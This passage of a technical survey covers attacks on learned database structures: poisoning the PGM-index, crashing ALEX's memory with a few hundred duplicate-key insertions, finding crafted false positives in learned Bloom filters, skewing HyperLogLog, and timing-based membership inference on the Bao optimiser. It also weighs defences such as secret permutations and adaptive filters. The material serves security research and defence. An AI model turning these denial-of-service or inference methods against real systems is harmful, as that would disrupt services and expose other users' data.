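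Sato and colleagues get a tighter upper bound by analysing a weaker index and a stronger attacker than the real ones. They divide the legitimate keys into blocks and fix the slope of the segments in each block before the attack. They also let the attacker insert duplicate keys. Each added key can then raise the largest error by at most half a slot, because it moves later keys up by one slot and the line can shift up by half a slot to compensate. If a line's largest error over a stretch of keys is 100 and the limit is 128, the attacker needs at least 56 poison keys to force a break there.

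This gives a minimum number of poison keys for every possible break. A shortest-path calculation then finds the most breaks that a given number of poison keys could cause within a block, and the method assigns keys one at a time, each to the block where it adds the most breaks. Since every simplification favours the attacker, no real attack can produce more segments than the resulting total. For the same table of 800 million keys, this upper bound falls from about 80 million segments to 1.23 million, and PGM-ATTACK produced 670,000.

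On every dataset tested, the ceiling was at most 1.92 times the segment count that PGM-ATTACK achieved. The attack therefore reached at least 52% of the highest count possible with the same number of keys. It may have come much closer, because the ceiling may be higher than any attack can reach.

### Size and speed after the attack

Lookups slowed far less than the index grew. On the real datasets, the PGM-index took at most 1.22 times as long to find a key, and on two of them the slowdown was no more than 2%. The limit on prediction error still held, so the final search did not get longer. Sato and colleagues think the larger set of segments probably caused more cache misses, though they did not count the misses. This is plausible on YCSB, where the index grew from about 10 kilobytes, small enough for a core's fastest cache, to 1.2 megabytes.

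The same poison keys slowed an RMI by up to 1.4 times across all the datasets. The earlier attack, which Kornaropoulos and colleagues designed for the RMI, slowed it by no more than 1.04 times in the same tests. Sato and colleagues suggest that squared error is a poor target because it gives too much weight to a few large mistakes. This is consistent with the fact that the work needed to correct a prediction grows only logarithmically with its error, although the older attack may also have been weaker because it assumes that every line covers the same number of keys. ALEX grew by up to 129 times when built from poisoned data, because it adds nodes where its lines fit badly.

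The team's non-learned counterpart was a B+-tree, the common B-tree variant. It grew by 10%, in line with the number of added keys, and its lookup time hardly changed. The attack therefore counts under the rule of including only attacks that the counterpart does not allow. It removed the PGM-index's speed advantage where it had one, but the index kept much of its size advantage. The poisoned PGM-index was still between 2.6 and 13 times smaller than the B+-tree on the real datasets, and at worst about 11% slower.

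### Could a real user do this?

Both lines of research assume an attacker who knows every legitimate key and inserts poison keys before the database builds the index. Kornaropoulos and colleagues justify the first assumption by noting that many indexed datasets are public or come from many contributors. That assumption is realistic for an open map database, where anyone can download the existing entries and submit new ones, but much less so for a shared commercial database, where access control hides other customers' rows. Kornaropoulos and colleagues also suggest that an attacker who knows only the general distribution of the keys could build a substitute dataset and use it to plan the attack.

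For the PGM-index, an attacker may not need a substitute. Where legitimate keys are evenly and thinly spread, a segment that follows them is almost flat over any short range of key values. With ε = 128, such a segment cannot cover 258 keys with consecutive values, because their slots span more than the 256 it can tolerate. A run of that length should therefore force a break wherever the attacker inserts it. Twenty million poison keys make about 77,500 such runs, and PGM-ATTACK added about 79,000 segments on YCSB with full knowledge of the data. This explanation is inferred from how the attack works and was not tested in the experiments. If it is right, secrecy gives the least protection to the tables where the attack has the largest relative effect.

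The attacker does not need to know ε exactly either. When Sato and colleagues planned the attack for the wrong value, the number of segments on YCSB still rose by a factor of at least 22.7 with a true ε of 128. On a less regular set of 800 million keys, assuming an ε of 32 instead of 128 reduced that factor from 2.5 to 1.36.

An attacker can still poison an existing index if the database rebuilds it from time to time, because keys inserted today will be there at the next rebuild. The legitimate keys may have changed by then, which matters more for an attack fitted to those keys than for blind runs. PGM-ATTACK took between 1 and 15 hours to choose its keys in the tests with ε = 128 and 10% poisoning, so it would work best on a table that changes slowly. The attacker must also be able to choose exact key values. If the system assigns record numbers itself, or indexes a scrambled form of the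 key that users cannot predict, neither version of the attack works as described.

Filtering out the poison keys is difficult. Standard robust regression looks for outliers, but these keys lie inside the normal range, next to legitimate ones. Kornaropoulos and colleagues considered TRIM, a defence that discards the training examples with the largest errors, and expected it to discard many legitimate keys too. It would also run very slowly, because removing a key changes the slots of all the larger ones. A database could more easily detect one account inserting millions of keys in short runs of consecutive numbers, but some legitimate programs number their records that way.

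The number of keys an attacker must insert is a greater obstacle. On a table of 200 million keys, 10% poisoning means inserting 20 million rows. At eight bytes each, the poison keys alone take up 160 megabytes, while the PGM-index on YCSB grew by only 1.2 megabytes. A user who wanted to fill the server's memory would do far more damage with the rows themselves, with or without a learned index. Even with 1% poisoning, the number of segments grew by a factor of 15.5 on YCSB, but by a factor of no more than 1.63 on the other real datasets. The slowdown matters more, but even in the worst case on the real datasets it added only about 0.16 microseconds to a PGM-index lookup. That could matter to an in-memory store answering millions of simple requests a second, but few users of an ordinary database would notice.

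## Insertions that force the worst case

PGM-ATTACK needed millions of keys to do modest damage, but some data structures fail after far fewer. In 2003, Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach introduced algorithmic complexity attacks, which exploit such structures. One of their targets was the hash table, which uses a fixed formula to assign keys to buckets, so a lookup searches only one bucket.

Suppose a hash table has 1,000 buckets and picks one using the last three digits of the key. With 10,000 ordinary keys, each bucket holds about ten. An attacker can send the keys 7, 1007, 2007 and so on, which all land in bucket 7. If each insertion first checks its bucket for an existing copy, 10,000 evenly spread keys need about 45,000 comparisons, while 10,000 colliding keys need about 50 million.

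Crosby and Wallach studied the hash tables in Perl, a web proxy and an intrusion detection system. Yang, Kornaropoulos and Cheng (2023), in *Algorithmic Complexity Attacks on Dynamic Learned Indexes*, point out that the attacker knew the full design of all three targets. The usual remedy is to mix a secret number into the hash formula so that outsiders cannot predict which keys will collide. An ordered index cannot scramble its keys this way without losing the ability to search a range, such as all orders placed in May.

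### How ALEX makes room for new keys

ALEX stores its records in leaves called data nodes. Each data node has a fitted line and an array with deliberate gaps between the keys. ALEX puts a new key in the slot that the line predicts. If that slot is taken, ALEX shifts the neighbouring keys only as far as the nearest gap, whereas inserting 20 into the packed seven-key array moved four other keys.

By default, ALEX keeps each array between 60% and 80% full. An array with 10,000 slots starts with 6,000 keys and can take 2,000 more. The next insertion makes ALEX either split the node or copy its keys into a larger array. The larger array is again 60% full, so it has about 13,300 slots.

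Internal nodes sit above the data nodes, and each has its own line and an array of pointers. Each pointer covers an equal slice of the node's key range, so a line is enough to find the right one. If a data node covers several slices, several neighbouring pointers lead to it.

ALEX also counts the search steps and shifts in each data node. If these counts greatly exceed its estimates from when it created the node, it splits the node by cutting its key range in half. Each half needs its own pointer. If the parent has only one pointer to the old node, ALEX doubles the parent's whole pointer array, including the pointers to unchanged nodes.

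### Four splits

Halving the range only helps if it separates the keys, and copies of the same key always stay together. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with an internal node that covers the keys from 0 to 20 and has two pointers. The right-hand data node, which covers 10 to 20, holds 200 copies of the key 13. Each new copy has to push earlier ones aside, so the node's cost rises. One more copy takes the cost over the limit, and ALEX starts splitting:

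| Splits so far | Range of the node holding every copy of 13 | Pointers in the parent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 to 20 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 to 15 | 4 |
| 2 | 12.5 to 15 | 8 |
| 3 | 12.5 to 13.75 | 16 |
| 4 | 12.5 to 13.125 | 32 |

After four splits, one node still holds all 201 copies, and its cost is still too high. Sixteen of the 32 pointers lead to the node for 0 to 10, which the attacker never touched. Each split adds one data node but doubles the pointer array, so the array grows exponentially with the number of splits.

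A pointer takes eight bytes on a modern machine, so after 20 splits the array reaches 16 MB, ALEX's default limit for an internal node. ALEX then creates another internal node further down the tree, and the splitting continues there. A single insertion can trigger this entire sequence.

A B-tree avoids this because it splits a full page into halves with about the same number of keys, whatever their values. Two hundred copies of 13 would fill some extra pages, and the tree would grow roughly in proportion to the data. The attack is therefore a new risk that ALEX introduces relative to the B-tree, its non-learned counterpart, although other conventional structures, such as hash tables, can have similar weaknesses.

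### Attacking with neighbouring keys

Closely spaced keys can have a similar effect without duplicates. If an attacker packs many keys just above 10 in a range of 10–20, the first four halvings leave them together in the left-hand piece, which narrows to 10–15, 10–12.5, 10–11.25 and then 10–10.625. The keys separate only when the pieces become about as narrow as the cluster.

The attack by Schuster and colleagues requires only a sample of existing keys, to show roughly where the data lie, and no knowledge of ALEX's internal state. The attacker picks a position in the key range, inserts a run of consecutive keys beside it, and repeats this at other positions.

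The attack crashed ALEX within seconds in Schuster and colleagues' test, but the number of insertions it needs depends heavily on the data. Yang and colleagues reran the attack on indexes that already held 10 million keys, using runs of 10,000. It exhausted the memory of every machine they tried, up to 384 GB, after 1,024 insertions on YCSB and 2,069 on a set of combined map coordinates. On a set of longitudes, it needed 63 million insertions to exhaust 64 GB, and it failed to exhaust the two largest machines, where memory use stopped at 244 GB. On synthetic log-normal keys, 200 million insertions used only about 5 GB.

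Yang and colleagues explain that a run does serious damage only if it lands in the leftmost data node of some part of the tree. An attacker who cannot see the tree has to guess where such a node is. A run can also spill into the next node, or a split can divide it, and either may reduce the damage.

### Memory exhaustion with a few hundred copies

Inserting copies of a single key avoids these problems. The copies all land in the same node, and no split can separate them. In Yang and colleagues' tests, between 423 and 692 insertions were enough to exhaust the memory of machines with 64 to 384 GB, on all four datasets. The attacker needs only a key within the existing range.

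Adding memory hardly changed the number of insertions the attack needed. On the longitudes, it took 423 copies with 64 GB and 441 with 384 GB. More memory only makes the cascade last longer after the final insertion. On a 256 GB machine, memory use rose by 0.84 GB per second, so the server would have run out of memory in about five minutes. The limit on node size would produce a steady rise, because each pointer array stops doubling at 16 MB and further growth must come from new nodes.

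An attacker can spread the copies among ordinary requests, and a few hundred insertions are too few to trigger most rate limits. The attack works only if the index accepts duplicate keys, as an index on order dates must. An index on a column of unique account numbers would reject the second copy.

The same thing might therefore happen by accident. A shop that takes 500 orders a day and indexes them by date would insert 500 equal keys. Yang and colleagues did not test such a case, but their results suggest that the weakness is an ordinary software defect as well as a security problem.

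### Filling arrays at the right moment

Yang and colleagues' second memory attack exploits the gaps in the data nodes. When an array is 80% full, inserting one more key makes ALEX replace it with a larger array that is only 60% full, which leaves more memory unused. The attacker tries to trigger as many of these expansions as possible with a fixed number of keys.

An attacker who always targets the largest node can fail to make it expand. Suppose the attacker can insert 500 keys, and the largest node has 10,000 slots and 7,000 keys. That node needs 1,001 more keys before it expands, so inserting all 500 there would not trigger an expansion. A node with 2,000 slots and 1,500 keys needs only 101 more, and one with 1,000 slots and 780 keys needs only 21.

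This is a version of the knapsack problem, in which the goal is to pick the most valuable set of items that fits a weight limit. A node's weight is the number of keys needed to make it expand, and its value is the free space the expansion creates. To allow for repeated expansions, the attack gives a standard solver several options for each node and lets it pick one.

Planning this attack exactly requires full knowledge of the index. An attacker who knows only the general distribution of the keys can draw artificial keys from it, build a substitute ALEX index and use that to plan the attack. This worked almost as well as having full knowledge when the keys were the evenly spread YCSB keys, but much less well on map data, where the substitute matched the real index less closely.

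An attacker with full knowledge raised memory use by between about 13% and 33%, compared with inserting the same number of legitimate keys. ALEX's limits on how full its arrays can be prevent a much larger increase. An array that is 80% full uses 1.25 slots per key and one that is 60% full uses 1.67, so no choice of keys can make the arrays more than a third larger. The attack wastes memory but will not crash a server that has memory to spare.

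### Slowing the index down

To prevent the splitting cascade, Yang and colleagues changed ALEX to give a slow node a larger array instead of splitting it, but they found that this exposed a different weakness. Each expansion copies the whole node and refits its linear model. If a node holds a million keys and every 200 insertions force an expansion, ALEX copies about 5,000 keys for each one the attacker inserts.

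An attacker with full knowledge inserts runs of 200 or 600 consecutive keys into the middle of the longest packed stretch of the largest data node. An attacker who knows only the distribution of the keys uses a substitute index to choose where to insert the runs. An attacker who doesn't know the distribution either can sample the key range and insert the runs at random places.

On workloads of half insertions and half lookups, the first two kinds of attacker reduced the modified index's throughput by factors of 31 to 1,641. The paper's abstract highlights the larger figure, but it applies to a repair that Yang and colleagues describe as hypothetical. The original ALEX slowed by a factor of 2.1 to 8.8 on the same kind of workload and by up to 12 when 90% of requests were lookups. Its slowdown could not be measured on two datasets because ALEX ran out of memory.

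The attacker who did not know the distribution was less consistent. In most datasets the keys were spread over many data nodes, so a run often straddled two nodes and failed to trigger an expansion. The YCSB keys occupied far fewer nodes, and on that dataset this attacker made the modified index up to 11 times slower with only 2% of all requests.

### Attacks before and after construction

Allen Jue compared the two kinds of attack in *Poisoning Learned Index Structures*, published in April 2026. In the first, the attacker added 5% to 20% more keys before ALEX built the index, chosen to increase the squared error of a fitted line. Lookups took between 0.855 and 1.029 times as long as on a clean index, so some poisoned indexes were faster. Jue attributes most of the variation to noise.

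For the second, the attacker inserted keys in batches into a working index, and Jue timed lookups of the original keys after each batch. Lookups became up to 2.8 times slower. In one version of the attack, the attacker could see inside the index and placed keys beside the longest packed stretch of the largest node. In the other, the attacker drew keys at random from the whole range. The informed attack sometimes caused a slightly higher peak slowdown, but by the end the random attack often slowed lookups as much or more.

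This suggests that an attacker needs little knowledge of the index. It also makes the result harder to interpret, because random keys may resemble the growth of an innocent workload, and the 2.8-fold slowdown is relative to the index before any insertions. Jue recommends inserting the same number of genuine keys as a control, to show how much of the slowdown comes from the attacker's choice of keys. The run-time tests also did not include a B-tree, so they cannot show how much of the slowdown is specific to the learned index.

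The tests covered only ALEX and were small. The indexes attacked before construction held at most 100,000 keys, and those attacked at run time held between about 100,000 and a million. Jue also timed lookups separately from insertions, so the lookup times exclude the time ALEX spent copying and refitting nodes. Yang and colleagues may have found larger slowdowns because they measured the throughput of a mixed workload, which includes that time.

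Results also varied by dataset, and the Facebook dataset was the least affected. Its inserted keys looked widely spread, but most fell within a narrow part of the sorted order, so they disturbed only a small region of the index.

### Why the PGM-index study found the opposite

Jue's results for poisoning before construction seem to contradict those of Sato and colleagues, whose PGM-ATTACK keys enlarged ALEX by a factor of 98.6 on YCSB and 129 on evenly spread synthetic keys. The two studies attacked the same index, but differed in almost every other respect:

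| | *Poisoning Learned Index Structures* | Sato and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Keys in the table | Up to 100,000 | 200 million or 800 million |
| Aim when choosing poison keys | Raise a line's squared error | Force more straight segments |
| Poison keys, relative to legitimate ones | 5% to 20% | 10% |
| Main result for ALEX | Lookups at most 1.03 times slower | Index up to 129 times larger |

The different measures probably explain much of the disagreement. ALEX adds nodes where its lines fit badly, which keeps predictions accurate but uses more memory. An experiment that only times lookups can miss most of this damage, especially with 100,000 keys, which take up less than a megabyte and fit in a processor's cache.

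The attacks also differed in strength. In Sato and colleagues' tests, keys chosen to raise squared error barely slowed even the RMI, the index the attack was designed for. Jue's result therefore shows only that one fairly weak attack fails on small tables, not that ALEX tolerates poisoned data. Sato and colleagues also found that PGM-ATTACK slowed ALEX's lookups substantially.

Sato and colleagues report that PGM-ATTACK did more damage than two attacks designed for ALEX, the array-filling attack and the one by Schuster and colleagues. But Sato and colleagues put all the attackers' keys in the table before ALEX built the index, which removes most of the effect of the two ALEX attacks because they rely on what happens during insertion. ALEX can build its structure to fit keys that are already there, without the repeated splits that the same keys would cause if they arrived later.

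The comparison also left out the duplicate-key attack and the attack on speed. It shows that PGM-ATTACK was the strongest of the tested attacks on an index under construction, but does not rank it against attacks on a running index. A fairer test would deliver each set of keys both during construction and while the index is running, and measure memory, lookups and insertions in both cases. For someone who wants to crash a server, though, a few hundred copies of one key are more practical than the 20 million keys that PGM-ATTACK used on YCSB.

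### Possible repairs

Yang and colleagues discuss several fixes, all with drawbacks. ALEX could divide nodes by the number of keys, as a B-tree does, but the slices would then have unequal widths and ALEX could no longer use a simple line to find the right pointer. It could refuse duplicates, but many database columns contain them. A separate buffer for new keys would remove the need for gaps, but merging the buffer would require extra copying. Curves would follow irregular keys better than straight lines, but they take longer to fit and use.

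The only repair they tested was to expand slow nodes instead of splitting them, which led to the 1,641-fold slowdown. ALEX's insertion and splitting code had not changed when Jue attacked it in 2026, and the run-time attacks still slowed it down. Neither study tested later indexes such as APEX, which is designed for persistent memory. An index that still halves key ranges and doubles pointer arrays could have the same weakness, unless it stops splitting when a split fails to separate the keys.

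## Queries chosen to make a learned filter wrong

The attacks on ALEX and the PGM-index all rely on inserting keys. An attacker who can only send queries cannot change a model this way, but can look for queries the model gets wrong. In a learned index, a mistake only slows the lookup, but in a learned Bloom filter it can produce a wrong answer.

### How a Bloom filter makes mistakes

A Bloom filter records which keys are in a set, using much less memory than a list of them. It is an array of bits that all start at 0. To add a key, the filter uses several hash functions to compute positions in the array and sets the bits there to 1. To check a key, it reads the bits at that key's positions. If any of them is 0, the key is not in the set.

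Suppose the array has ten bits, numbered 0 to 9, and the two formulas take the last digit of the key and the last digit of the sum of its digits. Adding 15 sets bits 5 and 6, and adding 32 sets bits 2 and 5. The filter rejects 21 because bit 1 is still 0. Nobody added 42 either, but bits 2 and 6 are both 1, so the filter accepts it, which is a false positive. False negatives cannot happen, because bits never go back to 0.

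With n keys, m bits and k formulas that scatter keys at random, the false-positive rate is about

(1 − e^(−kn/m))^k

With the best choice of k, a filter needs about 1.44 × log2(1/rate) bits per key, which is 9.6 bits for a rate of 1% and 11 bits for 0.5%.

Storage engines such as LevelDB and RocksDB use Bloom filters to avoid reading the disk for keys that are not stored. A false positive causes a needless read, and other users of the same disk may have to wait for it. *Adversary Resilient Learned Bloom Filters* (Almashaqbeh, Bishop and Tirmazi, 2024) cites results from *LSM Trees in Adversarial Environments* (Tirmazi, 2025) in which crafted false positives made lookups up to eight times slower in RocksDB and twice as slow in LevelDB. Neither engine's filter contains a learned model. In other uses, a false positive does harm directly. Google Chrome once kept its list of malicious web addresses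 in a Bloom filter, so a false positive meant a warning about a harmless site.

### Putting a classifier in front

A learned Bloom filter, which Kraska and colleagues proposed along with the learned index, first uses a classifier to give each item a score between 0 and 1. For web addresses, the classifier might base the score on length, number of digits and unusual symbols. The filter accepts any address that scores above a threshold and sends the rest to a backup Bloom filter. The backup holds the members that the classifier scored too low, so the system still never rejects a member.

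A non-member can get a wrong "yes" in two ways. The classifier may accept it, which happens at a rate Fc. Otherwise, with probability 1 − Fc, the query goes to the backup filter, which wrongly accepts it at a rate Fb. The total rate is therefore

F = Fc + (1 − Fc) × Fb

If both rates are 0.5%, the total is 0.5% + 99.5% × 0.5%, or just under 1%. The total cannot fall below Fc, however good the backup filter is.

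A learned filter can save memory because its backup filter is smaller. An ordinary filter for a million keys with a false-positive rate of 1% takes up about 1.2 MB. If the classifier recognises half the keys, the backup filter holds only 500,000 and, at a rate of 0.5%, takes up about 0.69 MB. The learned version then saves memory if the classifier is smaller than about 0.5 MB. Almashaqbeh and colleagues report that the games company Roblox cut the cost of some production database queries by 25% using learned Bloom filters.

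### Why the formula fails for chosen queries

The rate Fc is an average over typical queries. If the classifier wrongly accepts 5 of 1,000 harmless addresses drawn from ordinary traffic, Fc is 0.5%, but for someone who sends only those five addresses the rate is 100%. Michael Mitzenmacher proved that the rate on a test set is close to the rate on later queries if both come from the same distribution. An attacker has no reason to draw queries from that distribution. If an attacker repeats known false positives until they make up 10% of all queries, a filter with a normal rate of 1% is wrong on that 10% and on 1% of the other 90%, or 10.9% of all queries.

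Sabale, Gatterbauer and Pandey (2026), in *How to Train Your Filter*, measured such an attack. They sent 5 million random queries to each filter, recorded the false positives, and mixed these into another 5 million queries. The more false positives they repeated, the more often the learned filters were wrong. But stacked filters, which have no classifier and instead store common false positives from a sample of past queries, got worse by the same amount. The attack is therefore weak evidence of a risk specific to learning, since any filter that cannot correct its mistakes will repeat them.

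Adaptive filters, which also have no classifier, had false-positive rates up to 1,000 times lower than those of the other filters. When the database finds that a queried key is not on disk, it reports the false positive to the filter. The filter then stores a few more bits of the hash of the key that the query wrongly matched, so that the same query no longer matches it.

Ordinary traffic can cause the same problem. When a few queries were far more common than the rest, the learned filters' results varied widely between training runs. On one dataset of web addresses, the false-positive rate came close to 50%, apparently because the classifier was wrong about popular addresses.

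### Finding new false positives

An attack that exploits the classifier itself has to find new false positives. A classifier usually gives similar addresses similar scores, so an attacker who has found one false positive is more likely to find others by trying similar addresses. This does not work against an ordinary filter, because a good hash function sends similar addresses to unrelated positions.

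In 2021, Pedro Reviriego and colleagues used such queries to attack learned filters for malicious web addresses. Almashaqbeh and colleagues describe two versions of the attack. In the first, the attacker can only send queries. The attacker tries addresses until the filter flags one as malicious, rightly or wrongly, then changes a small fraction of its bits to produce variants, many of which the classifier will also flag. In the second, the attacker can inspect the model and knows which changes matter. For example, the attacker might remove the "s" from "https" in a harmless address to make it look more suspicious.

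Reviriego and colleagues proposed two mitigations. One is to switch to an ordinary Bloom filter after detecting an attack, and the other is to add a second backup filter. They neither tested these mitigations nor proved that they work. An ordinary filter needs more memory than the learned one to achieve the same error rate, so a system that relies on switching must have that memory available when the attack comes.

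### A game that defines security

Naor and Yogev (2014), in *Bloom Filters in Adversarial Environments*, had already given a precise definition of security for filters without a classifier. They define it as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a set of n keys.
2. The system builds a filter for the set, using random choices that the attacker cannot see.
3. The attacker sends up to t queries, choosing each one after seeing the answers to the earlier ones.
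4. The attacker names a new key that is neither in the set nor among the queries, and wins if the filter accepts it.

A filter is secure for t queries and a rate ε if no attacker, even after seeing the answers to t queries, can find a new false positive with probability above ε.

Ordinary filters with published hash formulas can fail this test. In the ten-bit example, an attacker who learns that the filter accepts 15 and 32 knows that bits 2, 5 and 6 are set. The attacker can then work out, without sending another query, that it will also accept 42 and 66.

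Naor and Yogev proved that a filter using less memory than an exact list of the keys can be secure against attackers with realistic computing power only if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography assumes that they exist. Roughly, if they did not exist, an attacker could use the filter's answers to learn enough about its hidden memory to predict which other keys it would accept. Random noise in the answers does not remove the need for one-way functions.

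If one-way functions do exist, the filter can be protected with little extra time or memory. The system scrambles every key with a secret pseudorandom permutation, a reversible cipher whose output looks random to anyone without the secret, before adding or checking it. The attacker still sees which keys the filter accepts, but cannot predict where the filter will map a new key. The false-positive rate hardly changes, and the only extra memory is for the secret, typically 128 bits. Naor and Yogev used the AES cipher, which most modern processors run in hardware, and report that their filter was essentially as fast as an insecure one.

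### Secure learned filters

This repair does not work for a classifier. If the system scrambles an address first, the classifier can no longer use the address's length or symbols. Scrambling only the keys that go to the backup filter leaves the classifier open to attack, because it can accept a key that the backup filter never checks.

Almashaqbeh and colleagues extended the game to learned filters. Their strongest attackers can also run the training procedure and inspect the resulting model, but they cannot see the secret keys. In a milder version, the attacker chooses only a fraction of the queries and the rest are random. This is closer to a database with both honest and malicious users.

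In the paper's main construction, PRP-LBF, the classifier never accepts a key on its own. It divides the members into high and low scorers, and each group has a backup filter with its own secret permutation. Every query goes through one of these two filters. The proof covers attackers who choose all the queries, and it assumes that one-way functions exist, that the secrets stay secret and that the set does not change after construction. Security doesn't depend on the classifier being right, so poisoned training data cannot break the construction's security either.

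A second construction, Cuckoo-LBF, passes a harder test in which the attacker may decline to guess. The attacker gains 1/ε for a correct guess and loses 1/(1 − ε) for a wrong one, so random guessing gains nothing on average. With ε at 1%, the attacker gains 100 or loses about 1.01. The option to decline matters if a filter occasionally ends up accepting almost everything, because an attacker who notices can choose to guess only in those cases.

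This requires memory for a second backup filter, as large as the first, and for two secrets. With the million keys from before, two filters of 500,000 keys each at a false-positive rate of 0.5% take up 1.38 MB, the same as one ordinary filter for all the keys at that rate, so the classifier saves no memory.

To save memory, the system has to make the filter for high scorers less accurate. Few ordinary non-members reach it, so its errors hardly affect the average. At a rate of 10%, this filter shrinks to 0.30 MB, and the total rate for typical queries is

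0.5% × 10% + 99.5% × 0.5% ≈ 0.55%

An ordinary filter would need about 1.36 MB to achieve this rate, compared with 0.99 MB for the two filters plus the classifier. But an attacker who knows which keys score highly can send all queries to the weaker filter, where one in ten new guesses succeeds. That success rate is much lower than the near-certain success possible against an unprotected learned filter, but about 18 times the typical rate.

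Almashaqbeh and colleagues found the same trade-off in a calculation for 1.7 million malicious addresses and 2 MB of memory. PRP-LBF had a lower false-positive rate than Naor and Yogev's filter only when attackers sent less than half of the queries. For this calculation, they took the classifier's accuracy from earlier work and assumed that attackers divide their queries equally between the two filters. They also tested both constructions on a public set of addresses, without an attacker, and the learned versions usually had lower false-positive rates than their non-learned counterparts with the same memory.

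They did not measure speed, and slowness may be the larger drawback. In Sabale and colleagues' tests, learned filters answered queries at least 1,000 times more slowly than adaptive ones. Some of the gap arose because the learned filters were in Python and the adaptive filter was in C, but running the classifier took most of the time. PRP-LBF would also have to run a classifier for each query, and then a cipher. A slow filter can still be worthwhile if it avoids an even slower operation, such as a request to a distant server, but not if it only avoids a quick read from a local disk.

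### Hiding who is in the set

The security game covers only wrong answers, so a filter that is secure under it can still reveal its members. *Adversarially Robust Bloom Filters* (Tirmazi, 2025) addresses this with differential privacy, which limits how much one key's presence can change the probability of any result. Before building the filter, the system adds each possible non-member to the set as a decoy with a fixed probability q. An observer who finds a key in the set then can't be sure whether it is a real member or a decoy. The method also works for learned filters, because the classifier trains on the set after the decoys are added.

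Strong privacy requires many decoys. Suppose there are a million possible keys and 10,000 members. With q at 1%, the system adds about 9,900 decoys, roughly doubling the set, yet a key can still be 100 times as likely to appear in the set if it is a real member. To reduce this factor to 2, the system must add half of all non-members, about 495,000 keys. Tirmazi does not count decoys as false positives, but in a database each one causes the same needless disk read. A variant also leaves out some real members, which hides both membership and non-membership but makes the filter reject keys that are in the database.

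The same paper claims that, in all practical cases, ordinary Bloom filters with secret hash functions fail the test in which attackers may pass. The proof covers filters that are likely to fill up with 1s, but a filter of the usual design almost never does, because about half its bits stay at 0. The step from the proof to practical filters appears to rest on a reversed inequality, so whether they fail the test remains open.

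### A non-learned structure that secrecy does not protect

HyperLogLog, a widely used method for estimating how many distinct items a set contains, has no trained model but fails on inputs chosen to make it wrong. It hashes each item to a random-looking number and keeps only the most extreme values. A hash that starts with ten 0 bits occurs about once in 1,000 items, so seeing one suggests the set has about 1,000 distinct items. HyperLogLog reduces the error by dividing the items among k registers and combining their values.

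*Unmasking Vulnerabilities* (Ahmadian and Cohen, 2024) describes an attack on cardinality sketches, which use hash values to estimate how many distinct items a set contains. The attacker asks for estimates of many random subsets of a fixed pool, each containing about half of the items, and scores each item based on the average estimate for the subsets that included it. Items with extreme hash values push the estimates up, so they tend to score higher. A set made mostly of these items looks much larger than it is, and a set that leaves them out looks smaller.

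Sets built with four queries per register (256 to 8,192 queries for the sizes tested) made the estimates about 40% too high or too low. The attacker can send all the queries in one batch and needs only the answers. Ahmadian and Cohen suggest that someone could also build such a set by analysing a system's normal workload. A secret hash function would not help, because the attack never uses the function. They also prove that changing the formula that turns the registers into an estimate cannot fix the problem. It can raise the number of queries an attacker needs, but only to roughly the square of the number of registers.

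### What the classifier adds

The risk a learned filter adds depends on the filter it replaces, because filters without a model can fail too. Repeating known false positives works just as well against many non-learned filters, so that attack is not a particular weakness of learned filters. An attacker can already calculate new false positives for a standard Bloom filter from its earlier answers if its hash functions are public, but a learned filter's classifier adds an easier way to find them.

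The difference is much larger when the comparison is with a filter that scrambles its keys using a 128-bit secret, which stops attackers from predicting new false positives. Putting a classifier in front of that filter removes the protection, because the classifier needs the keys' real features as input. PRP-LBF restores the protection but loses some of the memory savings that were the reason for using a classifier.

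Neither kind of scrambling stops an attacker from repeating a false positive they have already found, because the game counts only new ones. Adaptive filters do stop this, but Sabale and colleagues leave combining an adaptive filter with a classifier to future work. Tirmazi also lists an open question about whether any learned filter that accepts new keys after construction can be provably secure.

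## Learning about other users from response times

A learned filter gives a yes-or-no answer, but most learned components show a user only how long a request took, which can still be enough to learn about other users. Schuster and colleagues built two timing attacks on research systems. An attacker uses one to try to find out whether somebody has run a particular database query, and the other to try to learn how other users' keys are distributed.

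### How Bao remembers a query

The first attack is on Bao, the optimiser that picks one of 48 sets of hints for each query. As Marcus, Negi and colleagues (2020) describe in *Bao*, the conventional optimiser first draws up a plan for the query under each set of hints, for example with one type of join forbidden. Bao then turns each plan into a tree of numbers that record the type of each operation and the conventional optimiser's estimates of its row count and cost. A neural network predicts how long each plan will take, and the database runs the one with the shortest predicted time.

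Bao then stores that plan with its measured running time. In most of the team's experiments, it kept the latest 2,000 of these records and retrained the network after every 100 queries.

Retraining lets one user's query affect another user's waiting time. Suppose the network wrongly predicts that a certain plan will be fast, and the first person to run the query waits 60 seconds. The next retraining uses that measured time to correct the prediction, and the network then picks a plan that takes 2 seconds. A second user who sends the same query and gets an answer in 2 seconds has some evidence that somebody ran it before.

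The difference in running time between a good plan and a bad one can be easy to measure. In one benchmark, forbidding loop joins made one query three times faster and another almost 50 times slower. For many other queries, the attacker sees no difference, because the plans take similar times or the network picks the same plan whatever it has trained on.

### Testing the attack

Membership inference means deciding whether a particular item was in a model's training data. The attacker usually sees the model's output, but here sees only a running time and has to infer from it which plan Bao chose, and then what Bao had trained on.

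Schuster and colleagues report that machine learning caused a database to reveal past queries. Showing that the model causes the leak requires a control with learning switched off, because the database's cache can also make a repeated query faster.

Precision and recall measure how well such an attack works. Precision is the share of the attacker's detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that the attacker detects.

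An invented example shows how high precision and low recall can go together. Suppose a network that has never seen the target picks the 60-second plan 15% of the time, and a network that has seen it does so 1% of the time. If both situations are equally likely, the probability after a 60-second wait that the target was not run is 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.01), or about 94%. Both networks usually produce a 2-second wait, so the attacker learns much only when Bao makes a mistake that training would have prevented.

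### Rare queries

In that example both situations are equally likely, so an attacker who guessed at random would be right half the time. The odds are seldom even for real queries. A dashboard may send the same query every few minutes, so everybody knows that somebody has run it. The queries worth spying on tend to be unusual, and nobody has run most of the unusual queries an attacker could think of.

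If other users have run 100 of 10,000 possible queries, and the attack's "run" verdicts have a recall of 0.25, the attack correctly flags 25 of the 100. If both kinds of verdict also have a precision of 0.9 when run and unrun queries are equally common, the false-alarm rate is one-ninth of the recall, or about 2.8%. That rate gives 275 false alarms among the 9,900 queries that nobody ran. Other users therefore ran only 25 of the 300 flagged queries, or about 8%.

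| Share of candidate queries that somebody ran | Chance that a query was run, after a "run" verdict | Chance that a query was run, after a "not run" verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 90% | 10% |
| 1 in 10 | 50% | 1.2% |
| 1 in 100 | 8.3% | 0.11% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 0.01% |

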